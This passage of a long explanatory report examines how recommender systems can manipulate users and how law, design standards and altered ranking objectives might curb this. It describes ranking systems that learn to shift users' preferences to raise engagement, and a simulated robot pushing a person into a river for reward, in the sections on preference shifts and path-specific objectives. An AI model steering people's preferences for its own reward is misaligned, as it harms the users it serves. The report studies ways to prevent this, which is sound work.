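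Their second paper includes a formula for ranking that weighs the buyer's benefit against the seller's:

score = λ × (value to the buyer − price) + (1 − λ) × (price − cost)

The weight λ is the share given to the buyer's benefit. Suppose kettle A is worth €50 to a buyer, sells for €40 and costs the shop €36. Kettle B is worth €48 to her, sells for €42 and costs the shop €30. She gains €10 from A and €6 from B, while the shop earns €4 from A and €12 from B. With λ = 1, only her benefit counts and A ranks first. With equal weights, A scores 7 and B scores 9. A ranks first only if her benefit gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

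The shopper would reasonably expect A under the heading "Recommended for you". An economist could defend putting B first because the shopper and the shop together gain €18 from B and only €14 from A, but the shopper didn't ask for the kettle with the largest combined gain.

Franck and Peitz's list of objectives covers all three cases. The shop is making money from its own offers, and the feed is pursuing engagement and retention. Other commercial objectives include selling sponsored places, learning about users' preferences and making users dependent on a company's other services. The list also includes welfare and the public interest, which cover the health app if it pushes exercise beyond what its user wants for herself. Departing from independent advice is therefore not always selfish. It isn't always manipulative either, since a salesperson on commission has a conflict of interest but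 can still say honestly which kettle is better value.

A conflict of interest gives a company a reason to mislead. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) model a monopolist that recommends a product whose quality people can judge only after buying it, and they identify conditions under which the firm recommends purchases that reduce welfare. This is hard to detect from outside the company, because a kettle may rank first for its profit margin, its reviews or its quick delivery.

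### Where EU law draws the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

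The harm requirement excludes most of what Susser and colleagues object to. Losing a few euros on a kettle is hardly significant harm, and the health app may harm only its user's understanding of her own choices. The feed is the most likely to fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, because the girl's vulnerability comes partly from her age and the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. A lonely 40-year-old would have less protection, unless a court accepted loneliness as a "specific social situation".

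The word "purposefully" in the first ban raises the problem of intent again. Writing about the draft law in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness. Including intent would exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally. This would avoid punishing accidents, but it could also excuse a company whose system had learned a harmful strategy that nobody could prove was planned.

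Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, is broader in some ways. It bars platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires neither intent nor significant harm, but it doesn't define manipulation.

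It also has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, so the shop's misleading heading would probably fall under consumer law. It also doesn't cover small companies or services that aren't online platforms under the DSA, such as a shop that sells only its own stock or a health app that doesn't publish its users' content.

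Article 25 would apply to the feed if its platform were large enough, but the article regulates interfaces. Its examples are giving one option more prominence when asking users to choose, repeatedly asking for a decision they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. These all concern buttons, menus and pop-ups. If the choice of videos doesn't count as part of the interface, a company could comply and still show the girl sad videos every night.

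## How is an ethical value turned into a requirement that can be tested?

To test whether a news app follows a rule such as "respect the reader's judgement", someone must first decide what the rule means for that app, what to measure, and which result would stop a release. Four methods organise parts of this work: value sensitive design, the IEEE 7000 standard, the guidance that Dainow and Brey wrote for the European Commission, and data protection by design.

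### What each method makes a team do

Value sensitive design dates from the 1990s. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* cites a 1997 book edited by Batya Friedman as an early demonstration. A team using the method carries out three kinds of investigation and repeats them as the design develops. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies the values at stake and everyone the product affects, including people who never use it, such as those who appear in a news app's stories. In the empirical investigation, it finds out what the people affected think and do. In the technical investigation, it examines how the design helps or hinders the values. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 techniques for this work.

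Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, admire the approach but argue that it lacks a fixed process that companies can follow consistently. IEEE 7000 provides one. IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved the standard in 2021, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that drafted it. The version adopted by the standards body ISO, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), states that its use is voluntary.

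A team following the standard first asks the people a product would affect what good and harm it would do if many people used it, how it would change users' character over time, and which principles are too important to give up. The team groups the answers into core values, ranks those values, and makes each one more specific. Under privacy, for example, people may want informed consent. The team could then require that laypeople can find and understand the information about data use, and set a number that testers can check. Engineers list whatever might stop the product from meeting the requirement and build a safeguard against each threat. The team records every step in a "value register", so a reviewer can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

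Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. They describe students who analysed a system for tracking older customers' location in a fashion shop. Students who had read such a list named privacy as the most important issue. Others talked to customers in the shop and found that the customers cared most about getting help quickly. The standard still requires teams to check their ranking of values against the law, so the shop couldn't ignore privacy.

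Dainow and Brey turn the six principles described earlier into 63 tasks spread over six phases of development, from setting objectives to final testing. While preparing data, for instance, the team assumes that the data are biased until it has shown otherwise. In final testing, the team treats a breach of an ethical requirement as seriously as a software bug and keeps working until the system complies. The guidance draws on two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, and isn't mandatory even for applicants to the EU research programme it was written for.

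Data protection by design is the only one of the four that is law. It grew out of "privacy by design", which Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, promoted from the 1990s. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 (it is separate from Article 25 of the DSA). It requires organisations to build safeguards into their use of personal data from the planning stage onwards. By default, they may process only the data they need for each specific purpose. For example, a news app that needs a reader's town for local stories shouldn't track her exact location by default. But the article is about personal data, so an app could collect very little and still first show the stories most likely to anger readers.

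### Evidence that the methods change products

The evidence is mostly case studies, and much of it comes from people who developed the methods. Spiekermann and Winkler count more than 200 case studies of value sensitive design. They report that students who applied IEEE 7000 to a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 ways it could promote them. They also say that IEEE 7000 detects ten times more potential harms than ordinary development. After a trial on Yoma, a UNICEF platform, the platform's chief technology officer estimated an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system.

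These results suggest that the process helps teams notice problems and reconsider their designs. They don't establish that users of the finished products were better off, which would require comparing similar products built with and without the method. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) itself lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the method's challenges.

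Dainow and Brey's document consists of instructions and reports no trial of them. Article 25 gives companies a legal reason to change their products, but it isn't evidence that they have done so. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy, so it doesn't explain how to build a fair ranking.

### Which values a company can measure

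*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) gives more specific guidance. It lists relevant values drawn from earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people, nearly all based in the United States. The team included academics and people from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC.

The paper describes three sources of data for measuring values. Behaviour, such as clicks and reading time, is plentiful but only loosely related to most values. Surveys can ask directly about a value, but few people answer them. Human raters can judge the content itself, although this is expensive and raters often disagree. The table applies these sources to some of the listed values.

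| Value | A possible measurement | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Ask users whether a post was worth their time | Only a small fraction of users answer |
| Diversity | Ask raters whether a set of stories offers constructive views from several sides | The team must score whole lists, not single stories |
| Safety | Ask raters to label hate speech | People disagree about the definition, and it changes |
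| Well-being | Ask users how satisfied they are with their lives | Life satisfaction also depends on much besides the feed |

Even a reasonable measurement can mislead. If older people read more slowly, a team that uses reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate older users' satisfaction. A measurement can also stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people have a reason to raise it, as when teachers prepare pupils for a test instead of teaching the subject. Stray and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to interview users and checking for what the measurements don't capture.

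The researchers also describe how a company might put a value into practice. Staff look for unintended consequences, develop a metric, build a change to the product, and test it on a small group of users. After release, they set a "guardrail", which limits how far later changes may lower the metric. The account relies heavily on the researchers' own experience, because companies publish little about this process.

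### A constructed example: a personalised news app

In this invented example, a regional newspaper wants its app to respect the reader's judgement, and its team derives two requirements from that value. The app must not rank stories according to a vulnerability it has inferred, such as depression, and readers must be able to see and correct their profiles. The second requirement needs two checks, because the app could let a reader delete an interest and still use it to rank stories.

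| Check | Metric | Test before release | Result that blocks release | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking on inferred vulnerability | Extra distressing stories in the top 20 | Pairs of simulated readers, one with signs of low mood | The difference could plausibly exceed 0.2 stories | Monthly comparison of volunteers |
| Readers can correct the profile | Share who delete a false interest within two minutes | 200 people, including 60 teenagers | Under 80% in any age group | Quarterly repeat with new people |
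| Corrections work | Extra stories on the deleted subject in the top 20 | Comparison with profiles that never had the interest | The difference could plausibly exceed 0.2 stories | Weekly check with automated accounts |

The learned numbers in a profile can reflect an illness that nobody has labelled, so banning a label such as "depressed" from the ranking would not be enough for the first check. The team therefore creates 1,000 pairs of simulated readers. Both readers in a pair open the same articles, but one reads in the middle of the night and keeps reopening the most upsetting stories.

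In the first version of the app, the night reader gets an average of 0.6 more distressing stories in the top 20, so the team can't release it. The engineers remove the time of day and repeat visits from the ranking's inputs, and the difference falls to 0.05. To allow for chance, the team also calculates a margin of error. If the differences within the 1,000 pairs have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 1.2/√1,000, or about 0.07. The true difference could plausibly be as high as 0.12, which is below the limit.

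With 100 pairs, the margin would be about 0.24 and the true difference could be as high as 0.29. The same average result would then block the release, so the team can't pass by running a small, imprecise test. A drawback of the change is that a nurse who reads the news after a night shift also loses some personalisation, even though nothing is wrong with her.

For the second check, the team plants a false interest in golf in each test user's profile. Of the 200 people, 171 (about 86%) delete it in time, including 138 of the 140 adults but only 33 of the 60 teenagers. The release cannot go ahead because the teenagers' rate is only 55%, even though the overall rate looks good.

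The third check would catch a system that removes the word "golf" from the profile page but still favours golf stories because of the numbers it has learned. If readers who deleted the interest keep getting more golf stories than readers who never had it, the correction hasn't worked.

Simulated readers behave only in ways the team thought of, so monitoring has to involve real readers. Each month, volunteers answer a short questionnaire about their mood, and the company keeps their answers separate from the ranking data. Among volunteers who chose the same topics, the team compares the stories shown to those with low scores and those with ordinary scores. If the share of distressing stories differs between the two groups by more than one in 20 for two months running, the company restores the previous version and investigates. The difference wouldn't prove that the app had inferred anyone's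 mood, because people who feel low may choose sadder stories themselves.

The newspaper has to choose the limits of 0.2 stories and 80% itself, because they don't follow from the phrase "respect the reader's judgement", and it should choose them before seeing the results. The three checks also cover only part of the value. The app could pass them all and still run misleading headlines, so the team would need further requirements for those.

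### What adolescents need

Testing each age group separately would catch some of the problems that general principles miss. *Inclusive Ethical Design for Recommender Systems*, a position paper on adolescents, points out that adolescents increasingly have the same online access as adults, often with little adult oversight, while research on children and AI concentrates on younger children. Recruiting a more diverse workforce won't bring in people who are too young to work at the company, and methods for involving the public in design generally assume that participants are adults. Adolescents also have a stake as creators, since they make much of what these systems recommend to their peers.

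The paper argues for standards that would include adolescents' views in the design process, though it reports no experiment and sets no thresholds. Including those views might change the requirements for the invented news app as well as the tests. A 15-year-old's interests may change quickly, so teenagers might want the app to forget inferred interests after a few months unless they choose to keep them. They might also want to lock the profile page, because the readable list of interests that helps them correct the app could also show a parent that they have been reading about sexuality.

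### Measuring diversity in the news

News researchers have done some of the most detailed work on turning a value into numbers. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, which is variety of any kind, from normative diversity, which serves a social goal such as democratic debate. Five stories about different sports are descriptively diverse but do little for democratic debate.

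In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), researchers from computer science, communication and media law proposed five normative metrics:

- **Calibration** measures how well the recommendations match a reader's preferences, for example in subject or complexity.
- **Fragmentation** measures how much recommendations differ between readers.
- **Activation** measures how emotional the recommended stories are.
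- **Representation** measures the balance of viewpoints or political parties.
- **Alternative voices** measures how much space minority groups get.

These early versions ignored the order of the stories. RADio, a framework that Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives more weight to those near the top. Suppose half the available stories are about the government and half about the opposition, and a reader's four stories are two about the government followed by two about the opposition. Counting each story equally, the balance is perfect. If the positions have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, however, the government stories have 1.5 of the total 2.08, or 72%. (RADio's actual formula is more elaborate.)

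RADio scores run from 0, when the two sets being compared don't differ, to 1, when they differ as much as possible. As *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) explains, neither end is good or bad in itself. A public broadcaster that wants the whole country to share some news might aim for a low fragmentation score, while a service for specialists might accept a high one. Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. *Democratizing News Recommenders* uses "alternative voices" for how far the framing of suggested stories differs from what the reader has read before, which needn't involve minority groups.

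An editor has to choose a target before a score can pass or fail. *D-RDW* (2025) set target values and measured the top 20 stories from each news recommender it compared. Because it used existing data, it tested the lists of stories but not their effects on readers. Stray and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether more varied stories increase tolerance, and they advise checking whether people react against opposing views.

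### What news organisations have tried

Public broadcasters can choose targets more easily because many already have a mission beyond attracting an audience. *Towards responsible media recommendation* (Elahi, Jannach and colleagues, 2021) cites the BBC's principles, which include representing its audience's different cultures and alternative opinions. The Swedish public broadcaster has come closer to a usable measure. According to Stray and colleagues, its editors rate each story for importance, public-service value and how long it will stay relevant. A recommender can use these ratings alongside clicks, but the ratings don't show whether readers become better informed.

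Elahi and colleagues wrote their paper with staff from the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK and commercial companies including TV 2, Schibsted and Amedia. They argue that commercial publishers may want balanced recommendations too, because one-sided ones could damage their reputation. But they cite two studies in which recommendations raised click-through rates on news sites by more than 30%, so publishers also have a reason to judge a recommender by clicks.

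At TV 2's film-streaming service, the researchers found that 44 of about 1,000 films received almost half of all views of front-page recommendations. A team could turn this figure into a requirement by limiting the share of these views that goes to the most popular titles. The reported imbalance isn't evidence that the company adopted such a limit or that viewers would have preferred one.

### Conflicts, checklists and business models

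Values can conflict, so meeting one requirement may mean failing another. In the news app, the company protects vulnerable readers partly by asking volunteers about their mental health, which puts the volunteers' privacy at risk. Stray and colleagues give a similar example, in which privacy is a reason not to infer that a user has a disease, even if early information could help that person.

IEEE 7000 asks teams to rank their values rather than trade them off. A ranking shows which value comes first, but not how much of another value to give up for it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no widely agreed process for deciding this. Defenders of written thresholds can reply that every product already balances competing values, and that writing the threshold down at least lets people see and dispute that balance.

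Teams may also complete a checklist without thinking. The students who read a list before studying the fashion shop illustrate how this can happen. Still, lists work well for routine problems that a busy engineer might otherwise forget, such as error logs that expose personal data. For less predictable problems, Dainow and Brey recommend consulting outside stakeholders and, where possible, an ethicist. They also want the people responsible for ethics to have the authority to enforce their decisions.

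The business model is the hardest obstacle for people inside a company to overcome. Spiekermann and Winkler report that when one telemedicine company used their method after it had already settled its business purpose, managers were reluctant to change the company's mission. Stray and colleagues describe a process that starts only after a company has decided to prioritise a value. If a test then shows that engagement falls, staff negotiate over whether the improvement in that value justifies the loss, and those with revenue targets may win.

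The two aims don't always conflict. More diverse recommendations often increase engagement, at least up to a point, so a company may adopt them for commercial reasons. When the aims do conflict, the requirement needs an independent editor or a law mandating risk assessments to protect it from people who would benefit from dropping it. The newspaper in the example could allow only its editor-in-chief to waive a threshold, and could publish every waiver. Its owners could still change that rule, but readers would be more likely to find out.

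## What can be changed in the ranking itself?

The engineers of the invented news app removed two inputs from its ranking but did not change its objective. The objective is the quantity that a ranking is designed to maximise, usually some form of engagement. If the objective rewards changing people's preferences, removing inputs may not help for long, because the system may start using other signals that have the same effect. Researchers have therefore tried changing the objective, either to prevent unwanted preference shifts or to favour something other than engagement.

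### Penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company estimate how a new ranking would change people's preferences before releasing it. A neural network learns to estimate a person's preferences, and how they will change next, from the company's existing logs of which lists people saw and what they picked. The logs don't record preferences, so engineers must supply a rule that links preferences to choices, for example that people are more likely to pick items they like more. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with this rule, predict the recorded choices.

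The company can then try the new ranking on simulated people. The ranking produces a list, the network simulates a choice from it, and both become part of the person's history for the next round. After many rounds, the engineers can see how preferences would probably change. The logs used to train the network should come from several rankings, because a new one may create histories unlike any the network has learned from.

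The engineers also have to decide which shifts to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly comfortable with, and penalise a ranking for departing from them. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, preferences change as they would if the person saw random recommendations, which the researchers call a natural shift. They measure the departure like this:

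distance = sum over time of (expected engagement under the induced preferences − expected engagement under the safe preferences)

The induced preferences are those the new ranking produces. Both terms use the items the person picks under that ranking, so the distance measures how much less those items would have appealed to someone whose preferences had followed the safe path.

Suppose two invented numbers describe a reader's interest in local news and celebrity gossip. After a month of the new ranking, her preferences are (0.2, 0.9), the induced preferences. Random recommendations would have led to (0.6, 0.5), the safe preferences. She picks an article that is mostly gossip, with invented scores of (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives an engagement of 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76 under the induced preferences and 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52 under the safe ones. This step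 adds the difference, 0.24, to the distance.

In training, the system maximises the sum of engagement under the induced, initial and natural preferences. (Subtracting a third of each of the two distances from ordinary engagement gives exactly a third of this sum.) If the reader started at (0.7, 0.4), the gossip ranking compares with one that favours local news as follows:

| | Gossip ranking | Local news ranking |
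|---|---|---|
| Induced preferences | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.65, 0.45) |
| Article picked | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Engagement under induced preferences | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Engagement under initial preferences | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Engagement under natural preferences | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1.74 | 1.83 |

The gossip ranking gets more engagement, but the local news ranking has the higher total, so a system with the penalty would choose it.

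The formula misses some changes in preferences because it counts only those that affect how much the items people pick appeal to them. Suppose a music service never plays jazz, and a listener loses interest in jazz but likes pop as much as before. Every pop song she picks would have appealed to her just as much under her old preferences, so the distance is zero.

### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected the service to satisfy. Users with certain tastes were more predictable in the simulation, so a system could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

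| Ranking | Engagement | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system drove most users' preferences to the same place. Its total was 35% lower than the short-sighted system's, which was 40% lower than that of the system with the penalty. The penalised system learned to maximise this total, so its higher score shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off.

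The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would agree. A company that currently uses a short-sighted ranking would lose less, because the penalised system's engagement was only 8% below the short-sighted one's.

These figures come from systems that trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on the network's imitation of users, to avoid exposing people to a harmful ranking during training. When the researchers did this, the penalised system still did much better, with a total of 15.52 compared with 3.36. But the network's estimate of the unpenalised system's total was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on such estimates would have correctly identified the better system but badly underestimated the problem with the other.

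### What counts as a natural shift

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a ranking with the way a person's preferences would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so they use random recommendations as the baseline instead. But random recommendations also influence people. If 70% of a site's articles are about celebrities, a random feed will be mostly about celebrities, and a reader whose preferences are supposed to develop naturally may acquire a taste for gossip.

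Leaving preferences where they started is not neutral either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences change with age, and that adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and the approval of their peers. A system that took a 13-year-old's tastes as its safe baseline would be resisting the ordinary changes of growing up by the time she was 16. Kanwal and Tran also point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately change what people want, often with wide approval. As Ashton and Franklin objected, a penalty on departures from random recommendations would also count against changes the person welcomes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless rankings, and prefer to err in that direction.

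A better definition may not solve the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences, and all eight may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. A company that adopts a shift penalty therefore has to choose a baseline and defend it, as the invented newspaper had to defend its limit of 0.2 stories.

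### Removing the reward for influence

A company could train its system to maximise only the chance of the next click, which removes the direct reward for user tampering. But feedback loops would remain, and the incentive can return if the company chooses between versions of the system by their long-term engagement. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted system pushed users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly, and got 24% less engagement. On a real service, short-sighted training would also give up harmless planning, such as avoiding a dull episode that would make a subscriber cancel.

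Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way for the system to keep planning ahead. It counts the later rewards of a recommendation, except those it earns by changing the user's preferences. In the earlier causal diagram, training ignores the path from the recommendation through the preferences to the reward. Farquhar et al. call preferences a "delicate" part of the system's environment, because it is hard to say which preferences are desirable and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately.

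Training can ignore that route by scoring each plan as if preferences had followed a default course, most simply by assuming that they stay as they are now. In the toy example with thirty posts, showing seven right-wing posts first raised the expected clicks from 12 to almost 18, because the annoyed reader clicked more left-wing posts afterwards. If training holds her probability of clicking a left-wing post at 0.4, the same plan scores only 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9. Showing left-wing posts throughout still scores 12, so training no longer favours annoying her.

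Engineers can also use an estimate of how preferences usually drift, or simulate how they would develop under a ranking the company trusts. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled option, but it requires a good model of users.

A system with this objective can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The robot earns 1 point by taking a long path and 10 by taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary learning system pushes the person into the river. A system with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. Similarly, a recommender could suggest political content to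 a reader who became interested in politics after talking to a neighbour. It would also respond to a change that it had caused by accident, just as the robot takes the short path after accidentally bumping the person into the river.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. With each of the three defaults, readers' interests drifted more slowly, predictions were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. These drawbacks are much smaller than those of the shift penalty, but the method also does less. Interests still drifted because the simulated readers grew keener on whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

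Removing a system's incentive to influence users makes it safe only if the influence it still has by accident is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose current views make radicalising content the most interesting available. A system that recommends whatever interests that user will radicalise them, even with no incentive to do so.

The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Experiments alone can't establish how much of a multi-step reward came through changes in users' preferences, so engineers must also make assumptions. They need a way to observe preferences, and somebody must decide what to protect from the system's influence. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but let the system increase readers' loyalty, because they reasoned that a good service may fairly earn it. Someone worried about compulsive use might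 protect loyalty as well.

### Ranking by values that people choose

Companies can also rank posts by what people say matters to them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests this with the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues also used, which come from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system calculates:

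score = sum of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a user gives tradition a weight of 1, personal security 0.25 and achievement −0.5. A post about a village festival and its safety patrol rates 2 for tradition and 4 for security, so it scores 2 + 1 = 3. A post in which someone boasts about a prize for folk dancing rates 4 for tradition and 4 for achievement, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2 and ranks lower.

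Clicks don't appear in this formula, so the system gains nothing by changing what the user clicks. But engagement still influenced the feed in the study, because the researchers reordered posts that X's algorithm had already selected.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 American users saw posts from their own X feeds side by side, ranked once by engagement and once by a value important to them. They picked the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one, 62%.

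Errors in the language model's ratings may explain some of the failures. Its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than individual human raters differed from the average of the other raters (1.07 points). A one-point error in the dancing post's rating for tradition would bring that post level with the festival post.

The researchers measured whether people recognised the new feed, but not whether they would choose it, spend longer on it or feel better for it. Each participant used the system in a single session. How much a company would lose by adopting such a feed is therefore unknown, but the loss could be large. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the average rank correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, so the company would give up almost all the information in its own ranking of those posts.

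Users could also shut out values they dislike. The researchers suggest limiting how far one person's settings can move a value from its usual share of people's feeds. That would protect some variety, but the company would sometimes overrule what people have asked for.

### Bridging-based ranking

Other researchers have changed rankings to improve relations between groups. Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. For instance, a system could predict how much Democrats and Republicans would each value a post, from 1 to 5, and rank posts by the lower number. A post with predicted ratings of 4 and 3 would rank above one with 5 and 2, although both average 3.5.

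Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this idea and several related ones on 9,386 American volunteers. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers chose two of the five algorithms themselves and found the other three through a competition judged by experts:

- **Uprank Bridging** reorders posts and comments by their average score for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
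- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also subtracts points for qualities such as fearmongering, moral outrage and insults.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties to value, with a score of at least 3 from each.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
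- **Add News** inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the person's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows each algorithm's effect relative to a control group of 2,729 people who kept the platforms' own rankings. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes a day.

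| Algorithm | Polarisation | Reported experiences | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
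| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Polarisation here means the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. Across all five algorithms, it fell by a small but statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. On the 100-point warmth scale, the gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees, though the true change could be anywhere from roughly zero to 3 degrees. About half of the narrowing seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party rather than warming to the other. Piccardi and colleagues got a similar reduction of 2.1 degrees by moving hostile posts down the feed on X.

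All five estimates point in the same direction, but the researchers compared every algorithm with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five results together. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would reach significance by chance. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although dropout rates were similar across the feeds.

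The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being. The estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough that an average change of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. The algorithms also didn't detectably change empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

People's reported experiences became slightly worse. The researchers asked whether participants had recently learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with someone, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest this happened because news is often upsetting, people may dislike posts that contradict their assumptions, and both algorithms showed posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow.

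These algorithms also try to change people, so they may conflict with the shift penalty. If a random feed wouldn't have made someone warmer towards the other party, the penalty could count that warmth as an unwanted shift. The volunteers had agreed to small changes in their feeds for research, but ordinary platform users would not have agreed to a project to alter their political feelings, even a benevolent one.

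### What a company would give up

The effect of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's algorithms on time spent depends on the platform. Together, the two algorithms that reorder posts by bridging qualities reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day, or about 7%, and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, or 11%, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes, also about 11%. Stray and colleagues report nearly identical figures for all five algorithms combined, which may be a mistake, since the five separate effects on X average only 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval, the most direct version of bridging, reduced time on X by about 17%.

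The rise on X is surprising if the company already ranks posts to keep people there as long as possible. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the best one for business, so a change that is good for society needn't cost the company anything. But their extension recorded only desktop use, so it would have missed any drop in the time participants spent on X on their phones, where most people use social media.

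They also left advertisements in their usual places and didn't measure revenue. If Facebook's income fell in proportion to viewing time, managers with revenue targets would find it hard to accept a 7% loss in exchange for a change of a few hundredths of a standard deviation in polarisation. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and other frequent posters would have a reason to write more constructively. The platform would have to risk losing viewing time to find out whether this is right.

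## Do explanations tell users why they see what they see?

A company can also leave its ranking as it is and explain it to users. Many people would welcome this. Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) described seeing posts on subjects they had never searched for. They usually had no idea why these posts appeared, and they wanted to know.

### Where explanations come from

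In the earlier ranking example, a like had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photograph scored 0.30 and a provocative opinion about cyclists scored 0.83. A company can produce an explanation for this ranking in three ways. The first is to take it from the model itself by splitting each score into the parts that come from likes and replies. The opinion gains 0.60 over the photograph because the reader is more likely to reply to it, and loses 0.07 because she is less likely to like it, so a truthful explanation would be "we put this first because you might reply to it".

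That doesn't explain why the system predicted a 0.08 chance of a reply. Engineers can investigate by changing her history and running the model again. Suppose they delete three arguments she once had about parking, and the predicted chance falls to 0.02. The opinion then scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 and drops below the photograph. The company could truthfully tell her that those arguments put the opinion first.

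An easier method is to search her history for something that resembles the post. If she once liked a photograph of a bicycle race, the company can write "because you like cycling" without checking whether that like affected the score. Finally, the company can give a language model some facts about her and the post and ask it to write a reason. The text will probably read well even if those facts did not affect the ranking.

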